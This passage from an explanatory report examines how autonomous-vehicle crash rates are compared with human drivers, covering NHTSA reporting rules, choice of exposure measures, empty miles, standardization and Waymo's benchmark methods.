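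The result depends heavily on the coders' judgment. Before they judged which incidents to count, Waymo had 372 driverless incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 1.8 times the human rate. Counting only the definite "yes" cases would have left 25 incidents, or 0.12 times the human rate, but the coders also included the "maybe" cases to be cautious.

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes in those miles. The difference would disappear only if the coders had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 incidents they marked "no", or 45 percent.

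The paper checks its coding against mentions of police in the federal records, with mixed results. The records mention police involvement in 16 percent of the "no" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 68 percent of the "yes" cases. The paper treats this as a sign that the coding was consistent and, if anything, counted too many Waymo crashes. But those percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 that the coders counted. Police may attend a crash without filing a report, and a driverless car may attract them, so the difference doesn't show that the coders counted too few crashes. Even adding 16 percent of Waymo's driverless "no" cases raises the ratio only to about 0.56, still well below 1.

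Waymo's advantage varied by the type of crash:

| Crash | Number for Waymo | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Side-impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| The car ran into the back of another | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle ran into the back of the car | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
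| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Waymo's injury rate was 81 percent below the human rate. Another seven Waymo crashes were nonfatal but had an unknown level of injury, and counting all seven as injuries would still leave the rate about 72 percent lower. The last two intervals include 1, so those data are compatible with no difference. The federal order also required companies to report even very light contact with cyclists, which may inflate Waymo's figure in that comparison.

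Waymo's overall rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

The paper describes its subjective coding as perhaps its main limitation, since the narratives often lack detail and companies redacted parts of most of them. The areas also don't match exactly, because the human figures for San Francisco cover Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Official mileage for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of a data error, but the paper reports that this did not affect its conclusions. It also notes that reading every narrative will become impractical as fleets grow.

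### A reporting rule that changed in 2025

Lin and colleagues point out that the SGO exists to monitor incidents, not to compare systems. NHTSA wanted to learn quickly about possible safety defects, and it has changed the rules when it thought that would serve this purpose better.

Until June 16, 2025, an operator of an automated driving system had to report any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, any property damage or injury, if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then raised the threshold to $1,000 in expected damage for crashes that cause only property damage. Operators must still report smaller damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

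Crash rates from before and after that date therefore can't be compared directly. Suppose a fleet had 10 reportable crashes per million miles, and in 4 of them another car lightly bumped a stationary robotaxi. Under the new rule, its rate would fall to 6 with no change in the driving. Light bumps by the robotaxi would still be counted, so the robotaxi would appear to be the striking vehicle in a larger share of reported crashes.

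The amendment may even affect counts of injuries. Under the amended order's list of triggers, companies must report a crash with an injury only if someone goes to hospital or the crash qualifies on other grounds. Waymo, however, states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. If another car taps a robotaxi from behind, causing $500 of damage and a sore neck that needs no hospital visit, the order no longer seems to require a report, although a company may still file one. Airbag deployments, trips to hospital and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists are safer choices for tracking a fleet over time, since all versions of the order cover them.

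The reporting rules for Level 2 systems, which a human driver supervises, are narrower still. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that manufacturers need not report crashes that result only in property damage or a towed vehicle. Manufacturers also can't report crashes they don't know about. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer, which may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A company whose cars reliably send crash data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars crash just as often.

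### Codes, tow trucks and company narratives

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how three easily missed features of the federal data can distort a count. Jang used a language model to sort the narratives of 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 by type of crash, and used the 828 incidents that happened by the end of 2024 for the comparison with human drivers. The paper mainly compares the mix of crash types, a method that belongs with measures of exposure.

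In the reporting form's field for the type of driver or operator, Waymo recorded its driverless cars as "None", while Cruise recorded its own as having a remote operator. Of the 456 incidents from 2021 to 2024 marked "None", 455 were Waymo's, so someone who selected only that code to study the whole industry would be studying almost only Waymo. Including the remote category gives 576 incidents, 121 of them from other companies, though a remote operator may have been driving in some of the added incidents. Teoh and colleagues used both codes.

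Tows are also hard to compare. A private car is usually towed because it is seriously damaged, but a robotaxi company may tow a car because a light knock has disabled a sensor or because company policy forbids the car to continue. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage is unlikely to explain this difference, since the automated vehicle was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it.

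Counting these tows as a sign of severity can produce false differences. In a sample of crashes selected by injury, airbag deployment or any tow, the share of crashes that involved backing seemed to be 10.3 times as high for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes were left. The share of sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it. Kusano and colleagues had already left tow-aways out of their comparison for the same reason.

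The companies write the narratives and can leave out important facts. Jang used the model to judge, from the narrative alone, whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. It classified 18 percent of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed as not reportable, because the narratives never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by treating every recorded airbag deployment as reportable. The model also tended to follow the company's account of who hit whom. It identified the automated vehicle as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that it was.

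Language models could code incidents fast enough to keep up with growing fleets, but this one could not yet replace careful readers. On a sample similar to the IIHS one, it classified 27 percent of incidents as possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 22 percent. Its answer changed about 18 percent of the time when Jang added or removed irrelevant details, such as the operator's name.

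### Empty cars

An empty car has no occupants to injure, and 52 percent of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved one.

Jang compared how often crashes injured anyone, inside or outside the vehicles. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of 167 crashes involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the automated vehicle had someone aboard, the figure was 44 percent. Counting only occupied vehicles shrinks the gap from 37.5 to 21.8 percentage points, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the original gap. The adjustment is imperfect because a car carrying a paying passenger may take different routes, at different times and speeds, from one driving to its next pickup.

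This 42 percent concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash, so it can't be subtracted from the reduction in injury crashes. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of how much empty cars contribute to that reduction. Someone was or may have been injured in 15 of the 33 crashes involving occupied Waymo cars and 6 of the 31 involving empty ones. If the crashes involving empty cars had injured people as often as those involving occupied cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then be 0.58 per million miles, still about 61 percent below the human injury rate of 1.49. The numbers are small, but they suggest that empty cars explain some but not most of Waymo's advantage.

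Whether to remove this effect depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the aim is to compare how well two systems drive, empty cars bias the comparison, because a system gets credit for injuries it avoided only by having no passengers. Kusano and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of injury from the physics of each crash, regardless of whether anyone was in the car.

If the question is about total harm, having fewer people at risk can be a benefit. A human taxi driver can be hurt in a crash between fares, while an empty robotaxi has no one inside to hurt. But when robotaxis replace private cars, their empty miles add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the benefit.

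A person deciding whether to take a robotaxi needs to know the risk to people inside the car per mile driven with someone aboard. Neither total measures quite that, and Waymo does not publish its occupied miles separately.

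## Choosing the measure of exposure

After counting the same events for both systems, an evaluator has to choose what to divide the counts by. Lin and colleagues note that "the denominator defines the question". Crashes per mile measure the risk of driving a given distance, while crashes per trip measure the risk of getting someone to a destination. The system that does better on one measure can do worse on the other.

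In a hypothetical example, two robotaxi services each carry a million passengers, one at a time, an average of 5 miles on the same streets. Service C's cars park between passengers, while Service D's keep driving.

| | Service C | Service D |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles with a passenger | 5 million | 5 million |
| Empty miles | 1 million | 5 million |
| Crashes | 15 | 20 |
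| **Crashes per million miles** | **2.5** | **2.0** |
| **Crashes per million trips** | **15** | **20** |

D has the lower crash rate per mile, but C carried the same number of people the same distance with five fewer crashes. An engineer comparing the driving software would want the rate per mile, while a city deciding which service to license might care more about the rate per trip.

### What each denominator measures

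Vehicle miles are the usual choice for driving, partly because governments already estimate them for human drivers, but those estimates are coarse. According to *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks*, from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), national crash data describe the types of places where crashes happen, but national mileage data don't describe the types of places where people drive. UMTRI therefore estimated a crash rate from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, counting only driving in the conditions in which Cruise first planned to operate there.

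Person-miles count each mile once for every person aboard. A bus carrying 30 people could have five times a car's crash rate per vehicle mile and still have far fewer crashes per person-mile. This measure suits questions about moving people, but it can hide danger to people outside the vehicle, since adding passengers to a bus lowers its crash rate per person-mile without making pedestrians any safer.

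Hours matter because a stopped car adds no miles but can still be hit. In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human crashes, the Waymo car was stopped. Measuring by hours can also reverse which roads look riskier. Suppose a car has 1 crash per million miles on highways at 60 miles per hour, and 3 per million miles in cities at 15 miles per hour. Its crash rate per mile is three times as high in cities, but its rate per million hours is 60 on highways and 45 in cities.

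Encounters are the specific situations in which a crash could happen, such as crossing an intersection or meeting a pedestrian. They connect to miles in a simple way:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × crashes per encounter

Suppose two systems each crash once in every million left turns across traffic. One makes such a turn every 2 miles and the other every 10 miles, because its software plans routes that avoid them. The first has 0.5 left-turn crashes per million miles and the second has 0.1. The rate per turn shows that they turn equally well, while the rate per mile also reflects the second system's choice of route. However, encounters are difficult to record. If a car's own sensors do the counting, the total will omit the most dangerous encounters, those with pedestrians the car never detects.

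Software agents raise the same choice, with tasks, steps or running time as the candidates.

### How aviation handles the same problem

Aviation authorities have long reported accident rates per flight and per hour flown, and passenger deaths per passenger-mile. A large share of airline accidents happen during takeoff and landing, and every flight takes off and lands once, however far it goes. Dividing by distance therefore favors airlines that fly long routes.

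In another invented example, two airlines each have one accident per million flights. Each short-haul flight carries 100 people 500 miles in an hour and a quarter, and each long-haul flight carries 300 people 2,500 miles in five hours.

| Accidents per | Short-haul airline | Long-haul airline |
|---|---|---|
| Million flights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Million hours | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Billion aircraft miles | 2.0 | 0.4 |
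| 100 billion passenger-miles | 2.0 | 0.13 |

The long-haul airline looks equally safe, four times as safe, five times as safe or fifteen times as safe, depending on the denominator. A passenger faces the same chance of an accident on a flight with either airline. But someone traveling 2,500 miles could take one long flight or five short ones, and the five short flights together would carry five times the risk.

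Road crashes can happen anywhere along a journey, so miles are a better measure of exposure for driving than for flying. But some of a taxi's risk comes from stopping at the curb and from passengers opening doors, and that risk grows with the number of trips.

### Empty miles and added miles

Robotaxis drive empty to reach their next passenger, a charger or a depot. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, but working out whether empty cars crash more or less often than occupied ones requires separate mileage for each. If half the miles were empty, the two crash rates would be about equal, and if only a third were, empty cars would crash almost twice as often per mile.

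Empty miles also add to total driving, which can cancel out the benefit of a lower crash rate. If a service's crash rate is a fraction r of the human rate, it reduces total crashes only while it drives fewer than 1/r miles for each human mile it replaces. If r is 0.8, the limit is 1.25 miles. Even if every passenger would otherwise have driven the same distance, a service that drives one empty mile for every three with a passenger would exceed this limit, because it drives about 1.33 miles for each human mile it replaces.

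Waymo could add far more miles before losing its safety benefit, because its published injury-crash rate is 18 percent of its human benchmark. It would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before its own injury crashes outnumbered those it prevented. This calculation leaves out any crashes that the extra traffic causes among other road users.

### What happens when the mileage is missing

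Crash counts can rise while a system gets safer. Teoh and colleagues counted 16 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 47 in 2024. The cars' mileage in the same areas grew from 9.1 million to 40 million, so their crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

The researchers could not do this calculation for the other companies, which had not published usable mileage. In San Francisco, Cruise had 32 possibly reportable driverless crashes and Waymo had 25. Cruise would have matched Waymo's crash rate there if it had driven about 20.5 million miles, and the local human rate if it had driven about 13.3 million. If it had driven much less than 13.3 million miles, its crash rate would have been higher than both.

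The federal crash-reporting order does not fill this gap. NHTSA says it has not adjusted the crash counts for miles traveled or operational design domain (ODD), because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles go. When it first released the data, NHTSA warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another".

The totals can look absurd to anyone who ignores this warning. In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and about 3,704 reports involving Level 2 systems. Manufacturers have installed Level 2 systems in millions of vehicles, while Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, has a few thousand cars. Stricter reporting rules for automated driving systems explain some of the difference, but nobody can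 work out how much without mileage data.

IIHS urged NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports. The agency declined in the May notice, saying that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. NHTSA can still ask for mileage during an investigation. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to request the change. In a June letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

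Other rules may produce some of the missing data:

- California's new rules for autonomous vehicles require companies to report miles traveled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.
- The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would replace the federal order with a national database. Manufacturers would report total miles with the automated system engaged every quarter for at least five years, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel advanced the bill in February, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported.
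- The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in January, would make NHTSA require mileage reports, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey.

A quarterly total of miles would give only a crude crash rate. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report miles by month and location, and separate driverless miles from supervised ones. Until companies do so, evaluators sometimes estimate the mileage, as they have for Tesla's Robotaxi, and any error in the estimate makes the crash rate wrong too.

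### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

Partial mileage data can be worse than none because they produce a rate that looks sound. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, hit a tractor trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without seeking a recall. During the investigation, the agency used mileage and airbag data from Tesla to compare crash rates before and after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

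Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* quotes the agency's conclusion that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Elon Musk promptly tweeted the sentence, and Fortune (2017) reported that the data supported his claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents.

Two years later, Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) challenged the finding. The dispute was about how NHTSA had treated mileage missing from Tesla's data.

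Missing mileage can create such a drop even when a new feature has no effect. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before they receive the feature and 10,000 miles after. They have 12 airbag crashes in each period, so the true rate is 1.2 per million miles in both. Now suppose the earlier mileage is missing for 400 of the cars, and an analyst enters it as zero but still counts those cars' crashes. The rate before the feature becomes 12 crashes in 6 million miles, or 2.0 per million, so the feature appears to have cut the crash rate by 40 percent.

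The analyst could avoid this by leaving out both the miles and the crashes of the 400 cars and checking that the other 600 are similar to them. The analyst should also report how many cars had complete records.

Another limitation of NHTSA's measure is that it counted all miles driven after a car received Autosteer, whether or not the driver had switched it on. Even with perfect mileage data, the comparison would have measured the effect of having the feature, together with anything else that changed over the same period, and could not have shown how often cars crash while Autosteer is steering.

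### Using rear-end crashes in place of mileage

Some methods need no mileage at all. One is *quasi-induced exposure*, which uses crashes themselves to estimate how much a group of vehicles is on the road. When one car runs into the back of another, the car in front often did little to cause the crash beyond being there. If so, the number of times a fleet's cars are struck from behind should rise and fall with the amount they drive, and can stand in for mileage:

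ratio = times the fleet's cars strike another from behind ÷ times they are struck from behind

For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking to being struck in rear-end crashes is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one car in each role. Jang calculated the ratio for driverless cars in the federal data, using crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. It was 0.121 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means the driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times one struck them.

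The result stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 when Jang changed the definition of a reportable crash. Without Waymo, which dominates the data, it was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.45, so the evidence about the other companies is much weaker.

The method assumes that a car's own driving doesn't affect how often other cars hit it from behind. Abrupt braking would break this assumption and make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a fleet strikes 10 cars and is struck 100 times, for a ratio of 0.10. If a software update makes its cars brake for no reason and they are struck 200 times, the ratio improves to 0.05.

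Jang looked for signs of this problem by checking how often the cars were stationary when hit. In sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, the automated vehicle was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In rear-end crashes, it was stationary 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human-driven vehicles. Jang concludes that the data do not show the bias in rear-end crashes. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car struck while braking hard may still be moving.

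Waymo's mileage allows a better check. Per mile, its cars struck another vehicle from behind 0.09 times as often as human drivers did in the data from Teoh and colleagues, and were struck from behind 0.60 times as often. If Waymo's braking caused many extra crashes, the second figure would probably be above 1, unless something else about its driving or its roads offset them. Quasi-induced exposure would have given 0.09 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.15, which understates how much better Waymo was at not hitting the car in front. However, both rates are based on few crashes.

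Even a perfect ratio would cover only one kind of crash and would not measure how often a system hits pedestrians or drives into a pole.

### Comparing the mix of crash types

Another method that needs no mileage compares what share of each group's crashes are of each type. It can include every company that reports crashes. Jang found two differences between driverless cars and human drivers that held under every definition tried:

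- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in a left turn across oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones.
- For crashes involving only one vehicle, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56.

The language model that sorted the crashes matched the crash type in the federal records only 74 percent of the time, so Jang tested whether its mistakes could explain these results. They could not explain the result for single-vehicle crashes, because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category, and correcting for this made the difference larger.

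The finding about turns is less secure. Federal records don't show directly whether one vehicle turned across another's path, so Jang counted every crash between a driverless car and another vehicle in which either was recorded as turning left or making a U-turn. This should overstate the number, yet the share of such crashes was still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the driverless cars' conditions, this upper limit rose to 1.24, so under that adjustment the finding depends on the model's coding. Even if the finding is right, the driverless cars may be better at such turns or may make fewer of them.

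A crash mix also can't show how often a system crashes. If a fleet began having three times as many crashes of every type, its mix would stay exactly the same. The connection between the two measures is:

ratio of shares = ratio of rates for that type ÷ ratio of rates for all crashes

Comparing each crash type's share of all crashes can be misleading. In the IIHS study, collisions with cyclists made up 4.7 percent of Waymo's crashes and 1.2 percent of human drivers' crashes, a nearly fourfold difference. Per mile, however, Waymo's rate of cyclist collisions was only 1.19 times the human rate. The share was higher for Waymo mainly because it had far fewer other crashes per mile than human drivers did.

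Shares of crashes by driving condition have the same weakness. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars might be worse at night, or they might do more of their driving then. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by lighting condition, so they could not tell which.

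## Adjusting for differences in conditions

An evaluator who has counted the same events and chosen a measure of exposure must also account for the roads, hours and weather in which each system operated. Location alone can make a large difference. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers on surface streets in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Compared with the national average, an ordinary Boston driver would look about three times as safe.

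The simplest statistical methods for removing such differences discard some of the data, and more elaborate ones change how much weight each part gets.

### Restriction and stratification

Restriction means comparing the systems only in conditions they share. If an evaluator restricts the earlier comparison of the invented systems A and B to city streets, A has 3.0 crashes per million miles and B has 4.0. The result is easy to understand, but it applies only to city driving and leaves out 135 of B's 175 crashes.

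Teoh and colleagues used restriction when they left freeways out of their comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Freeways accounted for 22 percent of the human drivers' police-reported crashes. On the remaining roads, the speed limits where crashes happened still differed greatly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45, where Waymo had none. The researchers had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not calculate a crash rate for each limit.

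Stratification keeps all the shared conditions but compares the systems within each one. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues divided 127 million driverless Waymo miles by time of day and by weekday or weekend, and did the same for human driving in the same counties. Waymo had lower rates of injury and airbag crashes than human drivers in every period. A system that does better in every stratum also does better on any mix of those strata, so the evaluator can rank the two systems without choosing a mix.

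The number of strata grows quickly, though. Five road types, four times of day, three kinds of weather and a weekday-weekend split make 120 combinations, so Waymo's 183 injury crashes through June 2026 would average about 1.5 in each.

Good strata describe circumstances the system didn't create. Suppose a robotaxi crashes less often because it drives more slowly than people do on the same street. An evaluator who compared it only with people driving equally slowly would remove the benefit of its lower speed from the comparison.

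### Direct standardization

Direct standardization turns the separate stratum rates back into a single number for each system, using one shared mix of conditions for both. On a mix that is half highway and half city, the invented systems score:

A = 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.0

B = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.75

The evaluator could also use either system's own mix, as long as both systems get the same one.

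| Shared mix | A | B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own: 10% highway, 90% city | 2.8 | 3.75 | 25% lower |
| Half and half | 2.0 | 2.75 | 27% lower |
| B's own: 90% highway, 10% city | 1.2 | 1.75 | 31% lower |

A is safer in every row. B seemed safer in the crude comparison because that compared A's 2.8 from the top row with B's 1.75 from the bottom row.

The size of A's lead depends a little on the mix of highway and city driving, and if neither system were better in both conditions, the ranking could depend on the mix too. Suppose a faulty update raised A's city rate from 3.0 to 5.0. A would still be better on highways, but B would have the lower overall rate on any mix with less than two-thirds highway driving. The evaluator should therefore choose a mix that fits the question, such as the driving a regulator expects in a particular state, and fix it before seeing the results.

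### Indirect standardization

Direct standardization needs a reliable rate for each system in every stratum, and a new system may have only a few crashes in some of them. Indirect standardization avoids this by using stratum rates from a large reference group, usually human drivers. The evaluator works out how many crashes that group would have had in the system's own mix of conditions, and compares the actual number with it:

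expected crashes = Σ (system's miles in a stratum × reference group's rate there)

ratio = actual crashes ÷ expected crashes

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate across four urban areas combined. However, the two groups divided their driving among those areas differently, with Los Angeles accounting for 10 percent of Waymo's miles but 41 percent of the human miles. The table adjusts for this by applying the human crash rate in each area to Waymo's mileage there.

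| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 131 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 21 | 6 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **50.0** | | **192** | **64** |

The ratio is 64 ÷ 192, or 0.33, which makes Waymo's rate 67 percent lower. The different mix of cities hardly mattered here.

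Direct standardization to the human mix of cities gives 68 percent, but that result is more sensitive to individual crashes. Austin had two of Waymo's 64 crashes but contributes 12 percent of the standardized rate, because human drivers did a larger share of their driving there than Waymo did. One more crash in Austin would raise Waymo's directly standardized rate by about 6 percent and the indirect ratio by less than 2 percent.

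### Why two "percent safer than humans" figures cannot be ranked

Indirect standardization compares each system with humans under the mix of conditions that system faces. That mix differs between systems, so the results are not a valid basis for ranking them against each other.

Suppose a system has 1.0 crash per million miles on highways and 3.0 in cities, while human drivers have 1.25 and 10. The system is 20 percent better than humans on highways and 70 percent better in cities. Its overall figure depends on where it drives:

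| | 90% city, 10% highway | 90% highway, 10% city |
|---|---|---|
| System's crashes per million miles | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Human rate on the same mix | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| **System compared with humans** | **69% lower** | **44% lower** |

The driving is identical in both columns, which use System A's rates. A worse system can even get the better figure. System B crashes more often than A on both kinds of road, but it would be 59 percent better than humans if it did 90 percent of its driving in cities, while A would be only 44 percent better if it drove mostly on highways.

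Such percentages are comparable if the two systems drive in the same mix of conditions, or if each system's advantage over humans is the same in all conditions. Neither is likely for companies operating in different cities.

Waymo's published results through June 2026 show how much the percentage can vary for a single system. The rates are measured in injury crashes per million miles.

| Place | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Waymo compared with humans |
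|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| **All** | **271.3** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **82% lower** |

If the Phoenix and San Francisco rows came from different companies, the San Francisco company would look far better by percentage, despite its higher crash rate. Los Angeles and Atlanta have nearly the same Waymo crash rate but percentages of 65 and 87. If Waymo moved some of its driving from Phoenix to San Francisco, and its rate in each city stayed the same, its overall crash rate and its overall percentage would both go up. Avoiding crashes on dangerous streets is a real benefit, but the percentage then depends on the streets as well as the software.

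A system's overall reduction in crashes also depends on which kinds of crash are common in the city where it drives. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles at intersections (15 instead of 404), but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). The same driving would produce a smaller overall reduction in a city where most injury crashes by human drivers were rear-end collisions.

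San Francisco strongly affects the overall 82 percent reduction. The city supplied 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the crashes expected from human drivers. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73 percent. The human benchmark for the city, including how Waymo built it, therefore deserves close attention.

### Reweighting

Reweighting makes one group resemble another by changing how much each driver, mile or crash counts. Each category's weight is the share it should have divided by the share it has in the data.

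In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) used this method on the same US camera study that supplied the attentive-driver benchmark. The study had recruited many young and old drivers because they have more crashes. People aged 16 to 24 were 37 percent of the sample but only 12 percent of licensed drivers, so their weight was 12 ÷ 37, or 0.32, and their 12.9 million miles counted as 4.1 million. Drivers aged 40 to 54 got a weight of 2.33, so their 4.6 million miles counted as 10.7 million. Goodall weighted each age group's crashes by the same factor as its miles.

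With a few simple strata, reweighting miles and crashes gives the same answer as standardization. Reweighting is more useful when there are many conditions, because a statistical model can estimate the weights without a separate crash rate for every combination. The main danger is very large weights. If 1 percent of the data must represent 20 percent of the target mix, every crash in that group counts 20 times, and one unusual crash can change the result.

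### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo starts with each county's human crash rate on surface streets, calculated with the method that Scanlon and Kusano published in 2023.

A county's average human crash rate can still be a poor benchmark for robotaxis, because they go where customers want rides. Waymo uses a spatial reweighting method that Chen and colleagues developed. The method divides the map into small cells, estimates the human crash rate in each, and weights each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

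In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their citywide average is 3.5. The human benchmark for a robotaxi company that does three-quarters of its driving downtown is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2, or 6.5. If the company's rate is 2.0, it is 43 percent below the citywide average but 69 percent below the benchmark for people driving where it drives.

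This adjustment is a form of indirect standardization, with map cells as strata. In January 2025, Waymo began publishing the distribution of its mileage across each city so that others could repeat the adjustment (Waymo, 2025). It now also publishes the human crashes and mileage for each cell. An insurance study that Jang describes similarly adjusted for location by calibrating its human benchmark to zip codes.

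The benchmark on Waymo's website does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. This probably understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers. Human drivers do 1.5 percent of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo reports that its fleet does about four times that share. Human crash rates in those hours are two to six times the average, depending on the city, the severity of the crash and the day of the week.

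In their time-of-day study, Scanlon and colleagues combined official figures for 2023 with traffic data from the company Inrix. They estimated that human drivers' crash rates would have been 1.41 to 1.71 times the average if they had driven in the same places and at the same times as Waymo. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 82 percent lower than this benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 88 percent. Without adjustment for place or time, the reduction would have been between 69 and 75 percent.

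The website's figure for injury crashes is also 82 percent, but the website covers more than twice as many Waymo miles, spread differently among the cities, so the matching figures do not mean that time of day makes no difference.

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist sets out good practice for studies like these. Lin and colleagues summarize it as advising researchers to use crash outcomes and exposure measures that match, and to account for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain (ODD). They take from it the broader principle that more data help only if they reduce uncertainty about whether the observations support the claim.

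The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can reflect very different reductions in the crash rate. In the checklist's example, which Waymo quotes, a gain of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by half when the starting point is 250,000, but by 25 percent when it is 750,000.

Scanlon and Kusano of Waymo helped write the checklist, as did Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, but the two organizations use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco.

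### The San Francisco gap

The two benchmarks differ partly because Teoh and colleagues did not correct their human injury rates for unreported crashes. The table applies Waymo's correction by dividing those rates by 0.68. All rates are injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | IIHS human rate | With the correction | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's ÷ corrected IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.0 |
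| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 3.6 |

After the correction, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but they are still 3.6 times apart in San Francisco. They still differ in the study period, the area, and the mix of streets within it. An earlier Waymo benchmark, from before the company used spatial reweighting, lets us estimate how much each difference contributes.

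| Human injury-crash rate for San Francisco | Rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, whole urban area, 2022–2024, corrected | 1.87 | – |
| IIHS, whole urban area, 2022 only, corrected | 2.04 | × 1.09 |
| Local benchmark used by Kusano and colleagues, 2022 data | 5.8 | × 2.8 |
| Waymo's current benchmark, reweighted by location | 6.71 | × 1.16 |

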